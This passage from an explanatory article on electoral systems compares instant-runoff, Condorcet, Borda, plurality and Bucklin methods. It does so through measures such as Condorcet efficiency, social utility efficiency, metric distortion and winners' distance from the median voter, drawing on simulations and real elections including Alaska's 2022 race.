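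Which candidates run could matter more than how voters rank them. A moderate whom many people like but few rank first has little chance under IRV, and so little reason to run, but could win under a Condorcet method. If more such candidates ran, the two methods would probably disagree more often than they do in the recorded elections. Primaries and withdrawals also affect who is on the ballot. Alaska's plurality primary reduces the field to four, and the independent Al Gross, who would have been the fourth candidate in the August election, withdrew before the vote.

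The American sample is also narrow. New York City, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland held 120 of the 182 elections, and New York's were party primaries. A place that abandons IRV after a bad result, as Burlington did after 2009, stops adding elections to the sample, which could make failures look slightly rarer than they are.

Finally, truncated ballots don't always show all of a voter's preferences, though some voters may have no preference among the candidates they leave out. In 95 of the 182 elections, the IRV winner finished with no more than half of all ballots cast, because so many ballots ranked neither finalist. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections where a limit on the number of rankings prevented voters from ranking every candidate, and in 38 of the other 110.

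Missing rankings probably make some failures look rarer. McCune and Graham-Squire suggest that short ballots reduce the number of cases in which a loser could win with less support, because they leave less room to move a candidate down. McCune and Wilson estimated the effect of missing rankings on how often IRV elects the Bucklin loser. If nobody has a majority of first places, this is usually the candidate with the fewest first and second places combined. They reduced each election to its last three candidates and completed each ballot that ranked only one of them, in proportion to the second choices of other voters with the same favourite. With the completed ballots, IRV elected the Bucklin loser in 11 of 325 Australian elections instead of 0, and in 9 of 401 American elections instead of 2.

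Completing Alaska's ballots by the same rule would increase Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola from 8,408 votes to about 25,600, because most Palin voters who gave a second choice chose him. He would still have the fewest first places, so IRV would still eliminate him first.

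## Measuring how representative a winner is: majority support and total utility

On Alaska's ballots, more voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse. The ballots don't record how strongly voters held these preferences, so we can't use them to determine whether Peltola's victory left the electorate slightly or much worse off. Either way, a violation frequency counts the election as one failure of the Condorcet criterion.

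Researchers judge how representative a winner is by majority support or by total utility. A Condorcet winner has majority support against every rival. A voter's utility for a candidate measures how good that candidate's victory would be for her, and a candidate's total utility is the sum over all voters. Spatial models usually define a voter's utility as minus her distance from the candidate, so the candidate with the smallest total distance has the highest total utility. Some studies measure only the winner's distance from the median voter.

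### Five measures

Let U(x) be the total utility of candidate x, w the winner of an election, and b the candidate with the highest total utility. Let M be the mean of U over all candidates, which is the expected total utility of a randomly chosen candidate.

- Condorcet efficiency is the probability that w is the Condorcet winner, given that there is one.
- Social utility efficiency is the average of U(w) − M over many elections, divided by the average of U(b) − M.
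- The frequency of electing the best candidate is the probability that U(w) is the highest total.
- The frequency of electing the worst candidate is the probability that U(w) is the lowest total.
- Metric distortion is the largest value that D(w)/D(b) can take in any election, where D(x) is the total distance between the voters and candidate x.

Social utility efficiency is 1 for a method that always elects the best candidate, 0 for a random choice, and negative for a method that does worse than that. It averages across elections how far the winner is above the candidates' mean utility, then divides by the same average for the best candidate, so elections in which the candidates differ greatly count for more. Suppose the best candidate in one election is 10 units above the mean and wins, while in another the best candidate is 1 unit above the mean and the winner is 1 unit below. The efficiency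 is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or about 0.82. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, in *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (2024), instead compute a score for each election and then average the scores. By their measure, the same two elections give (1 − 1)/2, or 0.

The two frequencies don't measure how far apart the candidates are, so electing a close second-best candidate counts against a method as much as electing a very bad one. Distortion measures only the worst case, regardless of how often it occurs.

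### The 100-voter example

The rankings in the 100-voter example fit a simple spatial model with A at −1, B at 0 and C at 1 on a line, though they do not determine anyone's utility. In this model, the 40 voters with the ranking ABC are at −1, the 35 with CBA at 1, the 13 with BAC at −0.1 and the 12 with BCA at 0.1. The voters' total distance from A is then 35 × 2 + 13 × 0.9 + 12 × 1.1 = 94.9.

| Candidate | Total distance | Score relative to a random choice | Ratio to the best |
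|---|---|---|---|
| B | 77.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 94.9 | −0.16 | 1.22 |
| C | 105.1 | −0.84 | 1.36 |

Picking a candidate at random gives a mean total of 92.5. B's total is 15 units higher and A's is 2.4 units lower, so A scores −2.4/15. Plurality and IRV, which elect A, therefore do slightly worse here than a random pick. Borda and every Condorcet method elect B.

The same ballots can give the opposite result if voters have different utilities. If every voter values her favourite at 1 and the other two at 0, the totals are 40 for A, 35 for C and 25 for B, so B, the Condorcet winner, has the lowest total utility. Any figure for utility depends on an assumption about how much voters lose when they get their second choice instead of their first.

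Majority support and total utility can conflict even with only two candidates. Suppose 51 voters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A is the majority choice, but B's total is 94.9 and A's is 51. Electing B would count as a failure in Condorcet efficiency, even though A is the worse candidate by total utility. Every ranked method that follows the majority between two candidates elects A, because ranked ballots don't show how slightly the 51 voters prefer A.

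### Condorcet efficiency in models

Under IAC, plurality's Condorcet efficiency in large three-candidate elections is 88.1% and Borda's is 91.1%. IRV does better than both, since it fails only when the Condorcet winner has the fewest first places. Call that candidate C, and write a, b and c for the shares of first places, whose density is again 120abc. C beats A with probability (1/2 − a)/b and beats B with probability (1/2 − b)/a. The probability that C beats both but comes last in first places is therefore the integral of

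120 × c × (1/2 − a) × (1/2 − b)

over the region where c is the smallest share and both a and b are below 1/2. The integral is 17/1728, and the three candidates together make that 17/576. Dividing by 15/16, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, gives a failure rate of 17/540. IRV's Condorcet efficiency under IAC is therefore 523/540, or 96.9%.

Spatial models can give very different results. Accurate Democracy, a website about voting methods, reproduces Condorcet efficiencies from simulations that John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen published in 1978. The simulations used four candidates, four issues and 1,000 voters. The last three columns differ in how widely the candidates are spread.

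| Method | IC | Low spread | Medium spread | High spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 91% | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| Borda | 89% | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| IRV | 92% | 32% | 60% | 84% |
| Plurality | 69% | 27% | 33% | 70% |

IRV has the highest efficiency of the four under IC but is far behind Borda and Coombs when the candidates cluster together. A one-dimensional example shows why. If voters follow a standard normal distribution and three candidates stand at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, only voters between −0.05 and 0.05, 4% of the electorate, rank the middle candidate first. With candidates at −2, 0 and 2, 68% do.

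IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of 181 American elections, a much better record than its results in the low-spread column. Real candidates may be more spread out than that column assumes, and the moderates whom IRV would eliminate may not run.

### Average utility

Robert Weber defined the first index of this kind, which he called effectiveness. In *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), he found Borda markedly more effective than plurality with three or more candidates. His model draws each voter's utility for each candidate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For m candidates and a large electorate, Weber derived an effectiveness of √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality and √(m/(m + 1)) for Borda. The table adds a method in which each voter votes for half the candidates, or as close to half as possible.

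| Candidates | Plurality | Vote for half | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 5 | 64.55% | 79.06% | 91.29% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 82.99% | 95.35% |

As the number of candidates grows without limit, plurality's effectiveness falls to zero and Borda's rises to 100%. Borda does so well because the assumed utilities fall, on average, in equal steps, with a voter's favourite among m candidates worth m/(m + 1) to her, her second choice (m − 1)/(m + 1), and so on. Borda points also fall in equal steps, so the Borda winner always has the highest expected total utility given the rankings, and no method that uses only rankings can do better in this model.

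The percentages also don't show how small the differences in total utility are. With a million voters and three candidates, the mean total is about 500,000, and the best candidate exceeds it by only about 244 on average. The plurality winner exceeds it by 183 and the Borda winner by 211. The model, like IC, makes every large election a near-tie.

With two candidates, no method in the table reaches 100%, because a lukewarm majority sometimes outvotes an intense minority. Samuel Merrill, who introduced the name "social utility efficiency", rescaled each voter's utilities to the same range before measuring it. With two candidates, each voter's utilities then become 1 for one candidate and 0 for the other, so the majority choice always has the higher total and every method gets 100%. The rescaling removes the conflict in the 51–49 example by giving every voter's preference equal weight.

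Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, used random and spatial models. Borda, Black's method and Coombs's method did well on both Condorcet and social utility efficiency. Plurality did badly on both. IRV, approval voting and plurality with a runoff were generally in between.

Survey respondents' ratings of politicians can replace invented utilities. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used "feeling thermometer" scores from American presidential election surveys between 1972 and 1984. Approval voting and a Condorcet method elected candidates with very similar average utilities, while plurality's winners had significantly lower ones. These scores are better evidence of actual opinions than Weber's independently drawn utilities, though a score of 60 may not mean the same thing to two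 respondents.

Later simulations tested more methods and more candidates. *On the performance of voting systems in spatial voting simulations* used up to 15 candidates and several distributions of voters and candidates. Condorcet methods generally came closest to minimizing voters' total disutility, regardless of the distribution. Holliday and Pacuit compared 36 methods in a spatial model with 15 parameters. Condorcet methods and Borda had the highest expected utility, and IRV and plurality did significantly worse.

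These results assume sincere ballots or, in Weber's case, voters who know nothing about how others will vote. The order of the methods can change when voters vote strategically based on how they expect others to vote.

### How often IRV elects the weakest candidate

A method whose winners are representative on average can still occasionally elect the worst candidate. McCune and Wilson calculated how often IRV does so in three-candidate elections. IRV never elects the Condorcet loser or the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, so they defined the weakest candidate in other ways, including as the candidate with the lowest Borda score, the most last-place votes or the lowest total utility.

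In large elections, IRV elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score 1.8% of the time under IAC and 2.8% under IC. It elects the candidate with the most last places 6.4% of the time under IAC and 7.2% under IC. If preferences are single-peaked and ballots are complete, IRV cannot elect the candidate with the most last places. The middle candidate then has no last places, so whichever of the other two has the most is last on more than half the ballots. That candidate is the Condorcet loser, which IRV never elects.

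Measuring total utility requires a spatial model. McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters for each of many distributions. The table shows how often IRV elected the candidate with the lowest total utility. The polarized electorates have clusters centred at −1 and 1 on each dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the last column, each voter has a 35% chance of ranking only her favourite, which matches the typical rate in American elections.

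| Electorate | Complete ballots | 35% rank only one |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, one cluster | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| One dimension, split 50–50 | 0.69% | 9.8% |
| One dimension, split 60–40 | 3.68% | 3.7% |
| Two dimensions, one cluster | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Two dimensions, each split 50–50 | 2.70% | 21.2% |
| Two dimensions, each split 60–40 | 3.59% | 3.9% |

With complete ballots, the failure usually begins when IRV eliminates a central Condorcet winner. The contest between the two remaining candidates can be close, and the one slightly further from the centre sometimes wins.

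Truncated ballots can also produce an unrepresentative winner when the electorate is evenly divided. Suppose one camp has a single candidate with 50% of the first places, and the other has two candidates with 25% each. One of the two is eliminated, and if 35% of that candidate's supporters ranked nobody else, only about 16 points transfer to the other. The first camp's candidate then wins by 50 to 41, even if most voters would be better off with the opponent. A head-to-head count of the same ballots gives the same result, which probably explains why McCune and Wilson found that truncation made Condorcet methods elect the lowest-utility candidate about as often as IRV. The 21.2% may be too high for real elections because the simulation truncates ballots at random, while real voters who rank only one candidate may care less about the others than the simulated voters do.

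Plurality elected the lowest-utility candidate much more often than IRV in the polarized two-dimensional models. With complete ballots, Condorcet methods did slightly better than IRV, and the gap was substantial only when the electorate was highly polarized.

The difference is larger when measured by Borda score. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, while IRV elected the candidate with the lowest score in 12.1% of elections in the two-dimensional model with even splits. It did so in only one of 325 Australian elections and one of 401 American ones when McCune and Wilson used real ballots, after reducing each election to three candidates and completing the ballots.

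### Worst-case guarantees

Averages depend on how often each kind of election occurs. Metric distortion avoids this dependence because it measures how bad the winner can be, assuming only that voters and candidates are points in some space and that voters rank nearer candidates higher. The space can have any number of dimensions, but its distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

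No deterministic method can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose 50 voters prefer A to B, 50 prefer B to A, and the method elects A. The first 50 might be halfway between the candidates, while the other 50 are exactly where B is. If the candidates are 1 unit apart, A's total distance is 50 × 1/2 + 50 × 1 = 75 and B's is 25, so the ratio is 3. If the method elects B instead, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio.

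A Condorcet winner never exceeds this bound. Let w be the Condorcet winner, b the candidate with the smallest total distance, d the distance between them and n the number of voters. A voter who prefers w must be at least d/2 from b. At least half of the voters prefer w, so b's total distance is at least nd/4. Those voters are no farther from w than from b, and each of the others is at most d farther from w, so w's total exceeds b's by at most nd/2. This difference is at most twice b's total, so w's total is at most three times b's.

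The Condorcet methods therefore differ in their guarantees only because of elections without a Condorcet winner. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the known results. Copeland's method has a distortion of 5. Researchers once conjectured that ranked pairs had a distortion of 3, but its distortion grows in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates.

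Plurality's worst-case distortion grows linearly with the number of candidates. Suppose W is at 0 and two nearly identical rivals, X and Y, are at 2. If 34 voters at 1 slightly prefer W, and the 66 voters at 2 split evenly between X and Y, W wins. W's total distance is 34 + 66 × 2 = 166 and X's is about 34, a ratio of 4.9. With m candidates, the ratio can approach 2m − 1. Borda's distortion also grows linearly, according to *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020).

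IRV avoids that problem in the example because eliminating Y transfers those votes to X. *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021) proves that IRV's distortion is at most 15 when everyone is on a line, however many candidates run. In general spaces, its distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, and at most as fast as the logarithm itself.

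| Method | Metric distortion with m candidates |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | Grows like m |
| Ranked pairs | Grows like √m |
| IRV | Grows at least like √(log m) and at most like log m |
| Copeland | 5 |
| Best possible without chance | 3 |

*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* gave the first method that achieves a distortion of 3. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) describes a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for every first-place vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, and the last candidate with any points wins. In the 100-voter example, B wins whatever the order of the voters, because A and C each have more voters ranking them last than they have points (47 against 40 for A, and 53 against 35 for C).

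Some newer papers study what a method can guarantee with less information. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) considers methods that use only the head-to-head margins. Without randomness, the lowest distortion such a method can guarantee is between 3.112 and 3.932, so the ideal guarantee of 3 requires information that the margins omit. Approval voting has no finite guarantee in general, because the result depends on where voters set their threshold for approval. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) obtains a guarantee that does not grow with the number of candidates when voters can consult a poll of first preferences.

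For methods that use chance, the best possible ratio is still unknown. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) puts it between 2.112 and 2.753, counting the winner's average distance over the random draws. Electing the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot already gives a ratio just below 3, better than Copeland's 5. But in the 100-voter example, the random ballot gives an average total distance of 94.1, while Copeland's method elects B, with a lower total of 77.5, which is a reason not to choose methods by distortion alone.

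The good guarantees also depend on the triangle inequality. Suppose 99 voters divide equally among A, C and D as their first choice, and all rank B second. B beats each rival by 66 to 33 and also wins under Borda. But if every voter values her favourite at 1 and everyone else at 0, B's total utility is zero. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) notes that when each voter's utilities only have to add up to 1, Copeland and Borda have unbounded distortion, while plurality's is of order m² for m candidates, and no deterministic method does better. Plurality's distortion is bounded because, with n voters, its winner has at least n/m first places, each from a voter who values the winner at 1/m or more. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², and no candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m².

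Both extremes assume that voters always rank a better candidate above a worse one, even when the difference is small. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) drops that assumption and derives bounds for plurality and Copeland's method when rankings are partly random, though it leaves open an exact formula for Copeland's.

### Comparing one voter's utility with another's

The oldest objection to total utility is that nothing a voter does reveals how her utility compares with anyone else's. If we multiply all of one voter's utilities by ten, her ranking and choices stay the same, but the totals change. In the 51–49 example, multiplying the utilities of the 51 by ten raises A's total to 510 and B's to 508, so A is now the best candidate.

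One reply is to fix the scale by convention, as Merrill did. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting* (2026) likewise equalizes all voters' inputs. This gives a definite answer, and one can defend it as equal treatment. However, the total no longer measures how much each person gains or loses, so it cannot reflect a minority's intense preferences, and taking those into account is what made total utility attractive.

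Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, replies that in a large population we may not need accurate comparisons. Suppose each voter's true contribution to the total is her utility multiplied by an unknown positive factor, and that we observe her utility only with an error. Assume that the factors average 1 with variance at most s², that the errors average zero with variance at most e², and that all are independent. Assume also that the mean of the squared utilities is below K² for every candidate. If the number of voters is at least

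8(K²s² + e²)/(pδ²),

then the candidate with the highest observed average has a true average within δ of the best, except with probability less than p. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, K is 5, s² is 1 and e² is 5. With 600,000 voters, the chosen candidate is then within 0.2 of the best, or 1.1% of the range, with a probability of at least 99%.

The proof works because overestimates for some voters cancel underestimates for others. They do not cancel if the people who prefer one candidate systematically care more. If we rescale the utilities in the 51–49 example to run from 0 to 1, we overestimate the intensity of every A supporter by a factor of ten, however many voters there are. When Pivato extends the result to ranked ballots, he explicitly requires that voters with some rankings not have systematically stronger preferences than voters with others. Whether that holds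 is an empirical question, and it seems least likely on issues that threaten a minority's basic interests.

Pivato also shows when majority support and total utility agree. For each pair of candidates, subtract each voter's utility for the second from their utility for the first. A majority prefers the first candidate if the median difference is positive, and the first candidate has higher total utility if the mean difference is positive. If the median and mean have the same sign for every pair, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. In the 51–49 example, the median difference between A and B is +0.1, so the majority prefers A, but the mean is −0.439, so B has higher total utility. A mean and a median are at most one standard deviation apart, so the two measures can conflict only when the mean difference is within one standard deviation of zero.

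Even if utilities could be compared perfectly, they could still represent different things. The Center for Election Science, which calls its version of the measure voter satisfaction efficiency, distinguishes a voter's satisfaction with the result from the benefit she eventually gets from the winner's actions in office. A thermometer score is closer to satisfaction.

### Whether the measures favour particular methods

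A Condorcet method has a Condorcet efficiency of 100% by definition. *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (Vandercruyssen, 1999) also measured Borda efficiency, on which Borda likewise scores 100% by definition. Range voting gets a perfect score on total utility if voters report their true utilities as grades. These measures can show how far other methods fall short, but the perfect scores are not evidence for the methods that achieve them.

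Models of utility can favour a method less visibly. In Weber's model, expected utilities are evenly spaced, which makes Borda the best of the ranked methods. Pivato proves that the Condorcet winner almost certainly has the highest total utility in a large electorate if voters' ideal points come from a single normal distribution and the candidates differ in their distance from its centre. Condorcet methods therefore succeed in such spatial models partly because of the set-up. If each voter instead divides the candidates into good and bad ones, with random differences within each group, approval voting comes close to the highest total utility.

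The best way to assign points depends on the distribution of utilities. Pivato shows that with three candidates, Borda is the best scoring rule for any symmetric distribution, as long as intensity is unrelated to ranking. With seven candidates and normally distributed utilities, the best points for the top four places are 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0, while Borda's, on the same scale, are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The best rule puts more weight than Borda does on the top and bottom places, because voters feel most strongly about those candidates.

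These objections apply most strongly to small differences between Borda and the Condorcet methods, whose order can depend on the model. They apply less to the finding that plurality elects poor candidates. Plurality did badly with Weber's independent utilities, in Merrill's spatial simulations and with survey ratings, and none of these comparisons used majority support as the standard. The main exception is the worst case without the triangle inequality, where plurality is optimal only because every method's guarantee is poor. The guarantee is of order m² for m candidates, so with ten candidates the best one could have roughly a hundred times the winner's total utility.

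### Majority rule as a value of its own

Someone may accept every utility in the 51–49 example and still think that A should win. On this view, elections are a way for equals to settle a disagreement, and a person's vote should not count for less because she feels less strongly. *Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) treats two ideas as principles: in a democracy the majority's choice should prevail, and a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes. B satisfies both principles in the 100-voter example.

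Majority rule also has the practical advantage that voters only have to compare candidates with one another. Nobody has to decide whether one voter's loss is greater than another's. If intense preferences counted for more, everyone would have a reason to claim to have them.

The reply is that ignoring intensity is also a choice about whose interests count, and sometimes a harsh one. In the 51–49 example, electing A gives each majority voter a tenth of what it takes from each minority voter. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin objects to Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because it prevents a method from responding to the intensity of preferences. He proposes a weaker condition, under which a method's ranking of two candidates may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Borda is the only method that satisfies this condition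 together with several other axioms.

However, the number of candidates a voter ranks between two others is weak evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. If the 40 voters who rank ABC in the 100-voter example switch to ACB, Maskin's condition allows a method to treat their preference for A over B as stronger, even though they may only have changed their minds about C. The 51–49 election has no third candidate to rank between A and B, so Borda elects A, as majority rule does.

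## How close winners stand to the median voter

Some researchers judge a winner by distance from the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right. With this standard, they don't need to compare one voter's utility with another's, but they must place all voters and candidates on a single line, such as the left-right political spectrum.

### The median voter theorem

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if voters' preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite candidate beats every other candidate head to head.

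To prove this, line up the voters by the position of their favourite candidates, and let X be the favourite of the middle voter. Take any rival Y to the right of X. For the middle voter and everyone to her left, X is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and Y. These voters all prefer X to Y, and they are a majority. The same argument, with left and right swapped, covers rivals to the left of X.

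This proof, unlike the argument for spatial models, uses only the order of the candidates on the line, not the distances between them. In the 100-voter example, from left to right, 40 voters favour A, 25 favour B and 35 favour C. The two middle voters, the 50th and 51st, both favour B, so B beats A and C.

If voters also prefer nearer candidates, the median voter's favourite is the candidate nearest to her. When ballots are complete and sincere, no method can then elect anyone closer to the median than a Condorcet method does. Condorcet methods are therefore certain to come first in simulations under those conditions, though the simulations can still show how far other methods fall short.

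### How IRV eliminates central candidates

A central candidate has rivals on both sides and can lose first-place votes to each of them. IRV eliminates B in the 100-voter example for this reason. Atkinson and Ganz, in *Robust Electoral Competition*, give an election with the same first-place totals, 35% for Left, 25% for the median candidate and 40% for Right. Four-fifths of the median candidate's supporters prefer Left to Right, so after IRV eliminates her, Left wins 55 to 45. The median candidate would have beaten Left 65 to 35 and Right 60 to 40 head-to-head.

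In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (2023), Atkinson and Ganz study a simple model of this problem. One candidate stands at the median, and the other two are voters drawn at random, one from the left half of the electorate and one from the right. If the median candidate reaches the final count, she wins. Otherwise, whichever of the other two is nearer to the median wins.

Suppose the voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with the median candidate at 0 and her rivals at −l and r. She gets (l + r)/4 of the first-place votes, and her rivals get 1/2 − l/4 and 1/2 − r/4. IRV eliminates her if the sums 2l + r and l + 2r are both less than 2, which holds for two-thirds of the possible pairs of rivals, so it elects her a third of the time. Plurality elects her a sixth of the time, when both sums are greater than 2. Condorcet methods always elect her.

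Polarization can help or hurt the median candidate in this model, because it moves her rivals as well as the voters. With evenly spread voters, she gets 25% of first-place votes on average. If half of the voters within 0.5 of the median move beyond 0.5, her average falls to about 16%. But if half of the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 from the median move beyond 0.75, her average rises to about 27%, because her rivals become more extreme while she keeps all the voters near the centre. Atkinson and Ganz think American data fit the first pattern better, since voters have been leaving the centre.

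### How far from the median an IRV winner can be

IRV limits how extreme a winner can be when a moderate runs. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, place voters evenly on a line from 0 to 1. They prove that if at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner does too. If nobody stands there, IRV elects the candidate nearest to the centre.

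The proof considers the point in the count when only one candidate, X, remains between 1/6 and 5/6. If X has rivals on both sides, the nearest rival on the left and the nearest on the right are more than 2/3 apart. X gets half the voters between them, which is more than a third of the electorate. When three or more candidates remain, the one with the fewest votes has at most a third, so IRV cannot eliminate X. If X's remaining rivals are all on one side, X is closer to the centre than any of them and has a majority.

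No narrower interval centred on the median has this property. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.79, the first-place shares are 35%, 29.5% and 35.5%. IRV eliminates the candidate at the median, and the one at 0.79 wins the final count with 50.5%.

Plurality offers no such protection, even when several moderates run. Tomlinson and colleagues give an example with candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85. The first three split the left and centre, with 25%, 10% and 27.5% of the votes, so plurality elects the candidate at 0.85 with 37.5%. IRV eliminates the candidates at 0.3 and 0.2 in turn, and the one at 0.4 then wins with 62.5%. Under plurality, adding enough rivals in the right places can make any candidate win, except one at either end of the line. If candidates are also spread evenly at random, the plurality winner's position approaches a uniform distribution as the number of candidates grows.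 The IRV winner comes from outside the middle two-thirds with probability (1/3)^k for k candidates, or about 1.2% for four.

Two-thirds of the spectrum is a broad definition of moderate. AIhub's *The moderating effect of instant runoff voting* (2024) presents it as a deliberate relaxation of the standard that the median voter's favourite should always win. Condorcet methods meet that stricter standard, so if any candidate is within a given interval centred on the median, however narrow, no candidate outside it can win.

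The guarantee for IRV also weakens as voters polarize. Tomlinson and colleagues extend it to symmetric electorates with some concentration at the extremes, but only up to a threshold. If fewer than a third of the voters in a symmetric electorate are in the middle half of the line, even candidates at the two ends can eliminate one at the exact centre, because each of them gets more than a third of the first-place votes.

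### Simulated elections for every American state

*Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) estimated how far IRV winners would be from the median voter in each American state. Voters' positions came from more than 50,000 respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey. Each simulated election had four candidates drawn at random from the voters. Every voter knew the candidates' positions and ranked all four from nearest to furthest.

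Foley's Election Law Blog summary of a draft reports on 250,000 elections per state. In every state, Condorcet winners tended to be closer to the median voter than IRV winners were. The gap was much larger where the electorate had two separate peaks, as in Arizona. Atkinson and colleagues point out that these polarized states are where advocates hope IRV will reduce extremism.

Flanigan and Volić contrast these results with those of a follow-up study, whose researchers placed voters using a different ideology question from the same survey. They ran 100,000 elections per state, first under the same ideal conditions. On their scale, 0.14 is about one step, such as from centrist to somewhat conservative. In Michigan, where the two peaks are fairly balanced, the average distance from the median was 0.134 for Condorcet winners, 0.189 for IRV winners and 0.242 for plurality winners. IRV winners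 were 41% further from the median than Condorcet winners. In Vermont, which is less polarized, the average distance was 0.059 for Condorcet winners and 0.067 for IRV winners, a difference of 14%.

These simulations are consistent with Tomlinson and colleagues' theorem. Averaged over all the states and the District of Columbia, the winner's distance from the median voter was 0.101 for Condorcet methods, 0.142 for IRV and 0.197 for plurality.

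### The effect of incomplete ballots

The follow-up study then tested less ideal voters. It used two kinds of truncated ballot. In one, voters left out candidates more than 0.26 away from them. In the other, 34% of voters, chosen at random, ranked only one candidate and another 20% ranked only two. In separate tests, voters abstained if no candidate was within 0.14, or misjudged each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction. The final model combined distance-based truncation, abstention and misjudged positions.

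The table shows the winners' average distance from the median voter across all states, with four candidates and electorates modelled with two peaks. The Bucklin method counts first places, then adds second places, then third, until some candidate appears on more than half the ballots. It elects the candidate with the highest count at that point.

| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet | IRV | IRV's extra distance | Borda | Bucklin |
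|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| Leave out distant candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% | 0.157 | 0.137 |
| Truncate at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% | 0.127 | 0.110 |
| Abstain if no candidate is near | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% | 0.158 | 0.155 |
| Misjudge positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| Combined model | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% | 0.166 | 0.163 |

Distance-based truncation alone reduced the gap between IRV and Condorcet methods from 41% to 3%, while misjudged positions hardly affected the gap. It narrowed because the distance of Condorcet winners from the median rose from 0.101 to 0.144, while that of IRV winners rose only from 0.142 to 0.148.

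In the 100-voter example, B needs second-place support from C's 35 voters to beat A. If 21 of them list only C, A replaces B as the Condorcet winner. IRV elects A either way, because B has the fewest first places and is eliminated before any second choices are counted. Truncation therefore removes support that a central candidate needs under a Condorcet method but often can't use under IRV.

Random truncation probably hurts central candidates less because it also shortens the ballots of central voters, whose lower rankings have little effect on those candidates. In the example, B still beats A by about 48 to 40 if 35% of the voters on each wing list only their favourite. In the distance-based model, voters far out on the wings are the most likely to leave out a centrist, and a polarized state has many such voters.

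Borda and Bucklin can still elect a central candidate who has lost a head-to-head contest this way. With the 21 truncated ballots, B beats A by 104 Borda points to 93 if unranked candidates get no points, and still leads if those candidates share the unused points. B also wins under Bucklin, with 79 first and second places to A's 53. In the combined model with two-peaked electorates, Bucklin's winners were closest to the median voter on average in 29 states (counting the District of Columbia as one), Borda's in 21 and IRV's only in Vermont. Condorcet methods did not come closest in any state.

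In Alaska, the gap shrank but did not disappear. The average IRV winner was 23% further from the median than the average Condorcet winner in the combined model, compared with 36% under ideal conditions. IRV and Condorcet methods can also elect different candidates when their winners' average distances from the median are similar, as they did in about 35% of elections in one version of Michigan with a three-peaked electorate. There, IRV elected more candidates who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, while Condorcet methods elected more who were somewhat conservative.

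In real ranked-ballot elections, the two methods choose the same winner more than 99% of the time. Drawing four candidates at random from the electorate evidently produces many more close contests than real elections do, so even the 41% gap would rarely matter with the candidates who run now.

The follow-up's results depend on its assumptions about truncation. A voter at −0.5 facing candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 might well rank all three so as to place the candidate at 0.4 third, but under the distance rule she lists only the candidate at −0.4. Voters might also rank more candidates if a Condorcet method were in use, which would make the ideal model more realistic. The researchers doubt they would, because voters under IRV already have no real incentive to truncate and often do so anyway. How much a Condorcet method would favour moderates therefore depends largely on whether voters on the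 wings would rank them.

### Whether the median is the right standard

When voters and candidates are placed on a line, a candidate at the median voter's position beats a candidate anywhere else head-to-head and has the smallest total distance to the voters. Both results apply to real elections only if one line describes political opinion well enough.

With two issues, there may be no median. Suppose three voters have ideal points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The median on each issue is 0, but the second and third voters both prefer (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0). These medians also depend on how one describes the issues. If the axes are instead the sum and difference of the two positions, the medians are 1 and 0, which correspond to the point (0.5, 0.5).

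Tomlinson and colleagues cite wide-ranging evidence that American opinion is close to one-dimensional, since a person's view on taxes, immigration, climate change, guns or abortion predicts their views on the others well. The Center for Effective Government also reports that voters in partisan elections largely line up from left to right. Alaska's 2022 ballots fit this pattern fairly well. Begich stood between Peltola and Palin, and among voters who ranked Peltola or Palin first and gave a second choice, about 9% ranked the other second, ahead of Begich. A single line is a reasonable approximation for partisan elections, but it is harder to defend for a non-partisan city election or a party primary, where candidates may differ mainly in competence or local ties.

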